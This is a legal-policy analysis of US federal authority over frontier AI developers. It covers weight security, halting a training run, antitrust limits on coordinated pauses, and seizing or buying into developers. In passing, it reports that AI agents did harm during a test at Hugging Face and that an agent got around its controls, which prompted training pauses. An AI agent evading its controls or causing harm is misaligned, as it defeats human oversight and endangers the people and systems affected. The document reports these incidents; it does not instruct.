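CISA can issue binding directives on cybersecurity, but only to federal civilian agencies. A directive of June 10, 2026 requires agencies to prioritize fixes for software flaws based on factors such as whether attackers have already exploited a flaw and whether they could automate an attack, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. CISA could use this power to protect a copy of a model on an agency's computers, or on computers a contractor runs for the agency, but not to secure a developer's own data center.

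Congress has given some agencies the power to impose cybersecurity requirements on private companies. After criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline operators to take specific cybersecurity measures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires nuclear power plants to protect their computers. No agency has an equivalent power over AI developers.

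The FTC's data security cases require companies to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' information, but model weights ordinarily are not consumers' information. The Commission could argue that a stolen model would help criminals defraud consumers, or that the weights contained personal data the model had memorized.

The Commission's best case would be against a developer that lied about its security. California requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, so the Commission has statements to check. The Commission would have to show that a false statement was likely to matter to customers, and a developer that promised little would be hard to accuse of lying.

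### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop inventors from disclosing their inventions, even if they have never taken federal money. The patent office shows certain applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. Orders normally last a year, and the office can renew them. An inventor who willfully disobeys can go to prison for up to two years. Inventors harmed by an order can seek compensation.

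In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two privately invented encryption devices at the request of the National Security Agency, then withdrew them after public protests. It could impose a similar order on a new training method if a developer tried to patent it.

Weights would almost never come under such an order, because a patent application describes how an invention works and a developer has no reason to include trillions of numbers in it. Developers protect weights by keeping them secret. The Act governs disclosure and sets no general standard for computer security.

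### Whether the government could classify private weights

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, limits when officials can classify a dangerous model's weights to make its developer protect them. They may classify information only if it is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the government, and they must be able to describe how its disclosure could damage national security.

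The government would own a model's weights if it bought them outright, but a normal subscription or license leaves ownership with the developer. A model built under a federal contract might be "produced for" the government. Claude Gov is a harder case, since Anthropic made it for the government but built it from its own technology. Anthropic's commercial models, developed for everyone, would not count as "produced for" the government.

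The order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. Commerce did not originate the weights, so restricting their export would not bring them under the government's control, though a lawyer might argue otherwise.

The government would control any copy that a developer handed over for testing, and could probably classify its own test results, but the developer's original would remain private. Executive Order 14409 promises cybersecurity protections to developers that share models early, although Mondaq notes that it left officials to settle the safeguards for weights later. The promised protections cover what developers share, not security throughout the company.

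The President could rewrite the classification order to remove the requirement that the government own or control the information, but he would still need a statute to bind a company that had never agreed to keep government secrets. Congress has passed such a statute for nuclear information known as Restricted Data, and it applies whether or not the government owns the information.

A prosecutor might use the Espionage Act, which covers information "relating to the national defense." One provision punishes a person who lawfully holds such information and, through gross negligence, lets someone steal it. Read literally, it could apply to an executive who left a militarily useful model unguarded. But in *United States v. Heine* (1945), the Second Circuit refused to apply the Act to information that the armed forces had never tried to keep secret. Later courts have also asked whether the government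 closely held the information, a test that would exclude most commercial weights.

### A developer with weak security

RAND, a research organization, described five levels of security in its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*. Level 1 can stop amateurs, while level 5 is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access.

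Suppose an American developer has no government contracts or foreign investors, and has reached only security level 2, which stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals. Officials want level 4, which is designed to stop routine operations by leading state hacking groups. The developer's newest model has a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, so the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits.

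- At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy the file in 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours.
- If the developer limited traffic leaving the network to 1 megabit per second, the same copy would take about 185 days.

The limit would give staff much more time to notice a theft, but officials would need a legal basis for ordering it.

| Who might order it | Basis | Grade for this developer |
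|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Rules for classified work and defense contractors | None, without a contract |
| CISA | Binding directives | None |
| FTC | Unfair or deceptive practices | Arguable, but weak |
| Commerce Department | Conditions on a license to export weights | None, unless it seeks a license |
| Justice Department | A new rule under IEEPA | None, without a foreign transaction |
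| Patent office | Secrecy order | None, without a patent application |

Commerce could use section 705 of the Defense Production Act to make the developer report its security measures, as President Biden's order did, but not to make it improve them. If the FTC won a case, it could require a better security program. But the FTC would struggle to justify requiring level 4 under a standard of reasonable security, since few companies could stop a foreign intelligence service.

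State law will soon require more. From January 1, 2027, an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to adopt safeguards against theft of weights, tampering and unauthorized access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. The law will not give federal officials any power to enforce it.

Most of the bills in Congress would require developers to report stolen weights but not to prevent the theft. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, developers of designated models would have seven days to tell Commerce about stolen weights, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) also counts unauthorized access to weights as a "critical safety incident." But the bill would also have a new Commerce official set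 minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), and those requirements could include a federal standard for protecting weights.

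## Halting a training run

Suppose an American company is training a model on its own chips in its own data center. All its investors are American, and it has no federal contracts. It has not shared the model with anyone outside the company. On day 30 of a 90-day run, officials conclude from tests of an earlier model that the new one will probably be able to break into hospital networks or help people design weapons. They ask the company to stop, and it refuses.

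To compel a developer to stop a training run, an official would have to sign an order under some statute and make whatever finding it requires. The developer would probably ask a judge within days to block the order. A short interruption would achieve little, because developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model and can resume from the latest one.

### Closing devices under the Communications Act

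Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close radio stations and certain electronic devices, have their equipment removed, or let a federal department use them, even if no foreign party or interest is involved. He must first proclaim a war, a threat of war, a "state of public peril or disaster" or another national emergency, and must consider the action necessary for national security or defense. The section requires the government to pay owners for using their equipment but does not mention payment for closing it.

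The trigger would be easy to meet, because Congress has not defined a national emergency. The definition of a device also looks wide at first, since it covers any that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz. Computer chips emit weak radio waves in that range, and Bullock and colleagues think the definition could arguably cover most of the computers and data centers used for AI.

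But the device must also be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles." According to a note in the U.S. Code, Congress amended the section in 1951 to clarify the President's power over radio facilities that might help an enemy navigate. An enemy bomber crew could find a city by homing in on its radio station, but not on a server's stray emissions, which fade over a short distance.

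If a data center were already guiding drones, the government might plausibly argue that its model, which can plan a drone's route, is a navigational aid. That argument does not fit a model in the middle of a training run, because the model is not guiding anything.

Bullock and colleagues write that no President has ever used section 606(c). That appears to be true for computers, but not for radio. Three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt issued an order on the use and control of radio stations, which President Truman revoked in 1947.

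Section 606(d) covers wire communications and has no navigation clause. Congress added it in January 1942, after the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce reported favorably on it in *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941). The President can use it only during a state or threat of war involving the United States, which a dangerous American model would not create by itself. Even if he used it to cut the data center's outside lines, the chips inside could keep training.

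The President would have to issue the proclamation and findings, though a standing delegation lets the director of the White House science office carry out the rest. The company would argue that its data center is not a covered device, and it would probably win on the navigation clause alone. It could also argue that a power to control domestic computing needs clear authorization under the major questions doctrine, which six justices accept in domestic cases.

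### Nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, even when a private person works it out alone. Bullock and colleagues point out that an advanced model might infer this information, known as Restricted Data, from public sources.

If the Energy Department believes that someone is about to violate the Act, the Attorney General can ask a court to forbid it. The government used this power against *The Progressive* in 1979. To stop the training run, the department would have to find that the model was likely to reveal weapon designs. The Attorney General would then ask a judge to halt the run until the department's experts had examined the model.

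The company's best answer is that training a model discloses nothing. The Act's main prohibition covers communicating Restricted Data with reason to believe that someone will use it to harm the United States or help a foreign country. The company communicates nothing to outsiders while a partly trained model stays on its own computers. The government would have a much better case for an order barring the company from giving others access to the finished model. Even then, the company could raise a free speech defense, as the magazine did.

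The department could also try to write a regulation. Bullock and colleagues suggest it could declare that models failing certain safety criteria are likely to produce Restricted Data, and require their developers to apply for permits under its existing system. They think this is somewhat unlikely without new legislation. Mark and Scher treat the Act as a precedent for a new law on AI research, and expect the major questions doctrine to require new legislation before an agency can approve or refuse models.

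The Act also covers only nuclear information. If officials feared that the model would attack hospital networks, they could not use it at all.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Two other statutes let the government go to court before anyone has used a weapon. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 makes it a crime to knowingly develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to knowingly help a foreign state or an organization do so. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 is broader because it covers help given "in any way" to any person. Under both laws, the government can seek an injunction against preparing for the crime as well as committing it.

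Under either law, government lawyers would ask a federal judge to order the company to stop the training run. They would need evidence that the company was knowingly helping someone obtain a weapon, which would be very hard to find here because nobody outside the company has used the model. If officials warned the company that the model would explain how to make a nerve agent, the company could hardly deny knowing that some future customer might misuse it, but that is different from knowingly helping a particular person.

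The Supreme Court took this distinction seriously in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), when it held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that terrorists used their services. That case concerned a different statute, but the company would certainly cite it. The company would also cite *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which the Court refused to apply the chemical weapons law to a woman who had spread irritating chemicals on a rival's doorknob, because it would not assume that Congress had meant to cover ordinary local crimes.

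According to Bullock and colleagues, the government has never used either law to stop the creation or release of a technology that also has peaceful uses. To have a real case, it would need to show, for example, that the company was training the model for a group that wanted weapons.

The select agent law regulates the pathogens and toxins themselves. Congress passed it in 2002, after letters containing anthrax killed five people. Laboratories must follow federal rules on possessing, using and transferring the listed agents. The Department of Health and Human Services must also set "safeguard and security measures" to keep terrorists and other criminals from getting these agents.

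The department could try to write a rule on models by arguing that a model can give people access to a pathogen if it explains how to make one. Bullock and colleagues note that scholars have used the same provision to argue for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. But a DNA seller may hand over part of a dangerous organism, while a model provides only information. Bullock and colleagues expect courts to find that a licensing system based on this law alone exceeds the department's authority. The department would also need months to write the rule, and the run has 60 days left.

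### Orders that would slow the run

The Defense Production Act gives officials their best chance of halting a training run, because they could use it to take the chips for other work. The Defense Department could place a rated order for computing time. If the order took a quarter of the chips, a run with 60 days left would take 80 days to finish. An order for all the chips would stop the run until the order ended.

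The company could first invoke the exception for a supplier's own use. If Commerce overrode that, the company would argue in court that defense was a pretext. The government would then need to show that a defense program needed the computing and used it, and it would have trouble doing so if officials had spent a month asking the company to stop the training run.

Bullock and colleagues describe a bolder version, in which the government orders companies without safety approval to prioritize work other than dangerous models. Commerce could also try to order a company to leave its chips idle. Such orders would stop a training run directly, but they lack the connection to defense production that supports an ordinary rated order. Denying the company new chips would affect only later runs.

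The President could not use IEEPA to stop the run, because no foreigner has an interest in the chips or the weights. If some of the engineers were foreign nationals, he could arguably forbid the company to deal with them. Commerce could try something similar with an "is informed" letter requiring a license before those engineers received the project's technology or source code.

If a fifth of the engineers left the project, the others might need longer to fix hardware failures and software errors, but the chips would keep running. The letter would also be less disruptive than the one Anthropic received in June, because an employer knows which of its staff are foreign and can reassign them.

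The FTC could ask a court for an injunction if it believed the company was about to injure consumers unfairly. That would be hard to show for a model with no customers. The FTC could cite the July attack on Hugging Face, in which agents did harm during a test, before any release. A judge who accepted this argument would be more likely to order the company to improve the isolation of its systems than to abandon the run.

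Copyright law could also stop a run, but officials would not control the lawsuit. Authors and publishers have sued developers for training on their works. A developer could owe up to $150,000 for each work it infringed, or $15 billion for 100,000 works, and a judge could order it to stop using them. Bullock and colleagues thought such an order could briefly halt large training runs across the country, though they expected Congress to step in. Such a halt has become less likely since June 2025, when a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training on lawfully purchased books was fair use.

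### Cutting the power

A data center cannot train a model without electricity, but federal law gives officials little power to disconnect a particular customer. The Federal Power Act mostly leaves sales to final customers to the states. Section 202(c) lets the Energy Department order companies to connect, generate or deliver electricity during a war or an emergency such as a power shortage. An order might move electricity from the data center to a hospital or military base during a shortage, but the danger a model might pose is not a shortage that would justify such an order.

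Section 215A comes a little closer to a power to halt training. If the President identifies an emergency such as an imminent cyberattack on the grid, the Energy Department can issue orders to companies that own, operate or use critical electrical infrastructure. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the department can renew it. The department might argue that a model built to attack the grid created such an emergency and that the data center was a user of that infrastructure. But training a model is not itself an attack, and the department would need evidence that one was imminent. A company with its own gas turbines could also keep training without power from the grid.

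During California's energy crisis, Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush used the Defense Production Act to make suppliers keep selling electricity and natural gas to the state's utilities, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Using the act to leave a single customer without power would be new.

| Power | Who would act | Effect on the run | Grade in this case |
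|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | President | Stop | None |
| Atomic Energy Act | Attorney General, through a court | Stop | Arguable, but weak, and only for nuclear dangers |
| Biological and chemical weapons acts | Attorney General, through a court | Stop | None, unless the company knowingly helps a weapons maker |
| Select agent law | Health and Human Services | Stop, if a rule required approval | None |
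| Defense Production Act, order for computing time | Defense and Commerce | Slow, or stop if it takes every chip | Arguable, if a defense program needs the chips |
| Defense Production Act, order to leave chips idle | Commerce | Stop | Arguable, but weak |
| IEEPA | President | Slow, through foreign staff | None over the run; arguable over dealings with foreign staff |
| Export letter | Commerce | Slow, through foreign staff | Arguable |
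| FTC Act | FTC, through a court | Probably better safeguards | Arguable, but weak |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | President and Energy | Interrupt for 15 days at a time | Arguable, but weak |

The federal government cannot currently use any of these powers to stop the run. The most promising one depends on a military need for the chips, so any protection it gave the public from the model would be incidental.

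### Pausing alone and pausing together

The companies that paused training in 2026 did so by their own decision and could resume when they chose. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and slowed its other development work, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after another agent got around its controls.

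Under the September accord between the White House and six companies, a company's board could stop a training run, but a government official could not. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains that an independent committee of each board would make sure the company fixed any problems that auditors found.

A developer that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals. On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that developers in democratic countries coordinate. They could agree to require a model to pass safety checks before further training, or to limit training compute and the use of AI to improve AI. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day.

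Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued the companies in federal court in California, alleging that they had made an illegal agreement. The subscribers claim slower development makes their subscriptions less valuable. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they do not object to each company slowing down separately. They will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and supportive posts about an essay may not be enough.

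An explicit agreement would be riskier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as automatically illegal, including bare deals among competitors to produce less. They judge others by the "rule of reason," weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight thinks no safety argument is likely to save a pause that a court treats as automatically illegal.

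Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a poor defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended an agreement not to compete on price by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who say that competition makes them train models too quickly would be making a similar argument.

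Antitrust lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning applies to AI. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increases output and that the law protects limits needed for a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers hurt their case by calling for a slowdown. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he suggests that they should have proposed shared safety procedures and treated any delay as a consequence of those procedures. That approach would probably be safer in court, but an agreement on shared procedures might not stop any particular run.

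### The antitrust shield in section 708

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a way to make such an agreement lawful. It does not expire with the rest of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The process has five main steps:

1. The President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs. He can delegate the work to an official whom the Senate has confirmed.
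2. That official consults the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching companies, and obtains the Attorney General's approval to approach them.
3. The government issues rules, after public notice and comment, on how companies may develop and carry out agreements.
4. The companies draft the agreement at meetings that a federal official chairs and antitrust officials attend. The public gets seven days' notice and may attend unless the subject is one that the law allows officials to discuss privately, such as classified information. The government keeps a full transcript.
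5. The official in charge certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve its purpose, and must publish that finding in the Federal Register.

An agreement might commit every member to pause certain training when one of them discovers a dangerous capability, and to report its compute use to the others. A company sued under antitrust law for pausing could use the agreement as a defense, but it would have to prove that it had followed the terms and that the government had actively supervised the agreement. The defense would not cover members fixing subscription prices.

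Agreements last five years unless officials renew them. Either the Attorney General or the official in charge can change or end one at any time after consulting the other and the FTC. The protection for later conduct then stops immediately. An administration that wanted faster development could therefore make a joint pause legally dangerous.

The government has used section 708 agreements to increase supplies. In 2020 it helped companies work together on medical supplies for the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service, and President Trump has used section 708 for nuclear fuel and munitions. The FTC describes the agreements as a way to solve "production and distribution problems." A pause would reduce production, at least for a time, but the statute requires only that an agreement "help provide for the national defense." A pause meant to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure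 could meet that requirement. No published court decision has defined the limits of the antitrust defense, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*, so its use for a pause is open to argument.

It would also be slow. The munitions effort took nine months to reach its June 2026 launch, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. If an event has damaged or destroyed critical infrastructure, the President can let officials approach companies without the early consultation and publish the required notices later. That exception would not help officials who wanted to act before an attack.

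The administration has shown little interest in protecting a joint slowdown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. FTC Chairman Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging," an attempt to keep out new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division and would normally make the Attorney General's finding, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety.

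Woodward offered to meet any developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes one possible result, a review in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a proposed plan. Such a review might reassure developers about sharing technical information on threats, which the government's 2014 cybersecurity guidance already treats as unlikely to cause antitrust problems. It would reassure them less about an agreed pause, because the guidance does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development, and private customers could still sue.

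Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman has said developers need not wait for an exemption to start making their systems safer. He is right about work that each company can do alone, but a company 30 days into a 90-day run may refuse to stop mainly because it expects its rivals to continue. Section 708 could remove that reason if the rivals agreed to stop too, but officials cannot use it to force any of them to agree.

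## Taking control of a developer or its computers

If government staff ran a developer's computers, they could stop a training run without the developer's agreement. Officials might also want control so they could use a model for work its owner forbids, or keep a failing developer going. The control they seek could range from using a model against its owner's wishes to running a data center, directing the company, or owning it. Current law gives them less support as they seek more control of the company.

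### The steel seizure

In 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. A few hours before it was due to start, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States. They obeyed under protest, and the companies sued.

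The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3. Justice Black's majority opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, held that the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met those conditions. It had called the procedure in one of the statutes, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome." Congress had also rejected a proposal in 1947 to let the government seize plants during labor disputes. Black found no such power in the Constitution either, and said the matter was for Congress to decide.

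Courts now rely heavily on Justice Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts a President's actions into three categories:

1. If Congress has authorized the action, the President's power is at its greatest, and a challenger will have great difficulty defeating it.
2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President acts in a "zone of twilight," where the result depends heavily on circumstances.
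3. If the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the President's power is at its "lowest ebb." He can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. Congress had authorized the government to meet its own needs by seizing a plant that disobeyed a compulsory order, or by condemning the facilities and paying for them, but Truman had used neither power.

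### Seizing a developer without a statute

Suppose the President sent officials to take over a frontier developer's data centers because he thought its newest model was dangerous, and cited only his constitutional powers. The government would argue that the seizure fell in the second category, since Congress has passed no law on who may run an AI data center. The developer would argue that it fell in the third, and could point to two current statutes that define when officials may seize a plant and to the lapsed requisition title of the DPA.

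The developer probably has the better argument. The lapse is weaker evidence than the 1947 vote, since Congress can let a wartime power expire without meaning to forbid anything. But the two remaining statutes show that Congress still allows seizures only under particular conditions.

The President would have more freedom during an actual attack. Jackson gave the President wide latitude to command military force when using it "against the outside world," and Justice Douglas treated wartime seizures during military operations as a separate matter. If a foreign military were directing an attack from an American data center, a short seizure to stop it might be lawful on that basis, but fear of what a model might do later would not be enough.

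Truman lost the steel seizure case, but the government held the steel mills for about eight weeks because an appeals court suspended the first ruling against him. The owners then got back mills that could make steel as before, but a developer might get its data center back and still not know whether officials had kept a copy of the developer's model weights.

### Plants that refuse a government order

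Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act comes closest to a current power to seize a data center. It has no expiry date and does not require a war or an emergency. The U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* sets out the procedure:

1. The President determines that national security requires prompt delivery of "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces. Orders for the nuclear program also qualify.
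2. An agency orders them from a company whose "plant, mine, or other facility" can produce them, or could readily switch to producing them.
3. If the order is worth more than $25 million, the government must first notify the Armed Services Committees and wait through 60 days of continuous session, during which either house may disapprove. The Supreme Court ruled against such one-house vetoes in 1983, but the notice and the wait probably still apply.
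4. If the company refuses, or does not deliver the right goods on time and at the agreed price, the President may take "immediate possession" of the facility and run it through any agency.

The government must pay fair rent for the facility. Anyone who willfully refuses to give the order priority faces up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine.

A data center is clearly a facility, but it may not produce "articles or materials," because computing time and online access to a model are services. Section 18 does not mention services, though the DPA's allocation power expressly covers them. Model weights fit the phrase better, because a developer could deliver them on a drive. But in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade statute meant material things and so excluded digital files sent over the internet.

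The government could cite the Army's December 1944 seizure of Montgomery Ward stores as a more favorable precedent. The Army acted under a wartime law covering plants that manufactured, produced or mined useful articles. A district judge ruled that the law did not cover the stores because a retailer produced nothing. An appeals court disagreed and upheld the seizure, but the government returned the stores before the Supreme Court could decide the case. The Court then set aside the appeals court's ruling because the case was moot.

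Section 18 arguably applies if the Pentagon orders a copy of existing weights and the developer refuses. The President could take a data center only to produce what the government had ordered, so he could not use section 18 to shut the computers down. The developer could also avoid a seizure by filling the order.

The second statute, *Industrial mobilization* (10 U.S.C. § 4882, formerly § 2538), applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent." It lets the President order "products or materials" that a company usually makes or could make. If the company refuses, he may seize a plant that can manufacture "arms or ammunition, parts thereof, or necessary supplies for the armed forces." The owner again receives a fair rental.

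A model is a product in everyday speech, and the armed forces might well consider it a necessary supply. It is harder to argue that a data center is a plant that *manufactures* supplies. Section 4882 doesn't specify whether Congress must have declared war, so the government could argue that an undeclared conflict is enough. For a large order, it would be faster than section 18 because it has no waiting period in Congress, but its use against an AI developer is also only arguable.

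The Communications Act's emergency power over certain devices would add little, since a data center probably does not count as one.

### Using a model the government already has

Officials could misuse a model that a developer has already delivered without seizing anything. If the Pentagon used its copy of Claude for surveillance that the contract prohibits, Anthropic might be able to do little except sue for money, because it cannot switch the model off after delivery.

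Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, *Patent and copyright cases*, a patent owner whose invention the government uses without permission can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims, but no court can order the government to stop. Copyright owners are limited to the same kind of lawsuit. The section therefore works much like a compulsory license. It also protects contractors that act for the government with its consent.

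The sums awarded can be small. The Navy installed Bitmanagement's software on hundreds of thousands of computers, far more than it had paid for, and the company sued. The Federal Circuit held in 2021 that the Navy had infringed the copyright, and a court later awarded the company $154,400.

Section 1498 does not mention trade secrets, which may be the main legal protection for weights. Whether copyright protects weights is also unsettled, because copyright requires a human author and the training process sets their values. But in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that an owner generally cannot block an authorized taking if it can sue for compensation.

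The government can therefore use a delivered copy now if it is willing to pay for patent or copyright infringement. The copy would still behave as the developer trained it to, including refusing some requests. Section 1498 doesn't require a developer to hand over a newer version. To get one, officials would need a power to compel supply, such as Title I of the DPA.

### Condemnation and confiscation

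Eminent domain is the power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, and an official needs a statute that authorizes the taking. An agency that Congress has authorized to acquire real estate for a public purpose can generally ask a court to condemn the property. The government can get title immediately by depositing its estimate of the property's value with the court.

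The Pentagon could arguably condemn a data center's land and building this way if it had authority to acquire such a site. That argument is harder to make for the servers, because a company can unplug and move them. No general statute lets officials condemn servers, weights or an entire company. Congress could pass one because, as Black wrote, it can authorize the taking of private property for public use.

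IEEPA allows confiscation without that kind of payment, but only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack. According to the text on OpenJurist, the property must belong to a foreign person, organization or country that the President determines was involved in the hostilities or attack. President George W. Bush used the power against Iraqi state property in 2003 through Executive Order 13290, reprinted in the U.S. Code's notes to the section.

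Suppose a foreign company owned 4 percent of an American developer and helped carry out an attack on the United States. IEEPA would let the President confiscate that stake, but not the developer's data centers or weights, because those belong to an American company.

### What the government would have to pay

The government might be able to afford to seize a data center temporarily. If officials took a cluster of 100,000 chips, and similar chips rented for $3 an hour each, the cluster's rental value would be $300,000 an hour.

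- Chip-hours in a 30-day month: 100,000 × 720 = 72 million
- Rental for the month: 72 million × $3 = $216 million

The government could owe more if the seizure drove away customers. The Army took over a laundry during the Second World War, and in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim compensation for the lost value of its customer routes as well as for the plant. A developer that lost customers because the government took its computers would make a similar claim.

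Buying a whole developer would cost far more. *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (Day, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first public sale of shares, in November 2026, raised $81.3 billion. The piece is an opinion article hostile to the company, so the figure warrants caution. If the shares sold were a tenth of the company, the whole would be worth about $813 billion.

- Value of the whole company: $81.3 billion ÷ 0.10 = $813 billion
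- The Pentagon's request for DPA activities in fiscal 2027: $30.4 billion
- Value divided by the request: about 27

Even if investors had bought a fifth of the company, the total would be more than 13 times the request.

A seizure would still be possible if Congress had not appropriated money for it, because a permanent fund pays most court judgments against the United States. But a judge would be more skeptical of a claim that some old statute authorized the seizure. In *Bell Atlantic v. FCC* (1994), the D.C. Circuit refused to read a vague statute as authorizing a taking, partly because the government would have owed compensation that Congress had not approved.

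Compensation also depends on whether the seizure was lawful. In *Youngstown*, the government argued that the steel companies could sue for money if the seizure order turned out to be illegal. Black replied that earlier cases had cast doubt on the right to recover for an unlawful taking. A developer would therefore have good reason to ask a court to block the seizure immediately instead of waiting for compensation.

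### Directing the company

None of these statutes lets officials run a developer as a business. Officials could seize a plant under section 18, but they couldn't replace the chief executive, set the research agenda or decide which models to release. Congress has let regulators appoint the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to take charge of a failed bank, with the powers of its managers and shareholders, but no regulator has such a power over AI developers.

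| What officials want to do | Best basis without the developer's consent | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Use a copy they already hold | 28 U.S.C. § 1498, with payment | Usable now for patents and copyrights |
| Obtain a new copy | Title I of the DPA, or section 18 | Arguable |
| Run a data center | Section 18, or section 4882 in wartime | Arguable |
| Direct the company | No statute | None |
| Own the company | No statute | None |

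### Stakes that a company agrees to sell

The government can avoid most of these problems if the owners agree. In August 2025, it took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. President Trump has since boasted that the stake is worth more than $60 billion, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

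The Intel stake was a good investment, but it gave the government little control. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat and would vote with the board on most matters. A similar stake in a developer would not let officials stop a training run. The U.S. Steel "golden share" gives the government much more control, through veto rights, without a comparable investment.

AI developers have considered similar arrangements. In June 2026, President Trump spoke in favor of making AI companies "a partnership" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). A month later, Engadget relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested giving the government 5 percent of his company if Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta did the same. The talks were at an early stage, and any deal would reportedly need approval from Congress. At the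 assumed value of $813 billion, 5 percent of Anthropic would be worth about $41 billion, so the government could hardly buy such stakes without a large appropriation.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization has already begun through equity stakes, subsidies, procurement and national security vetoes. He suggests that governments take small non-voting stakes in companies that benefit from public computing power, energy support or defense contracts, which would give the public a share of the profits. Calling such stakes nationalization stretches the word, though, because a shareholder without a vote cannot direct the company.

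Officials would have more leverage over a developer that was running out of money. They could offer it a loan guarantee under Title III of the DPA and ask for board seats in return. A profitable developer could turn that offer down.

Altman has said it might be better if the government built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people at most work. He added that this did not seem likely "on the current trajectory," according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

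### Staff who can leave

jhallard, who did technical work at a frontier developer for several years, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a government that took over a developer might lose much of the developer's value because researchers would leave. A few researchers know things that make the difference between a leading model and a mediocre one, and they have written little of it down. Many are already rich, and California does not enforce agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. Those who stayed might work more slowly without openly refusing. A seized model would also lose its lead within months as rivals released better ones.

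No statute ensures that a developer's employees would keep working after the government took control. The DPA's priority power excludes employment contracts, and a seizure under section 18 leaves employment laws in force. Truman had an easier task because the steelworkers were willing to work for the government during the dispute.

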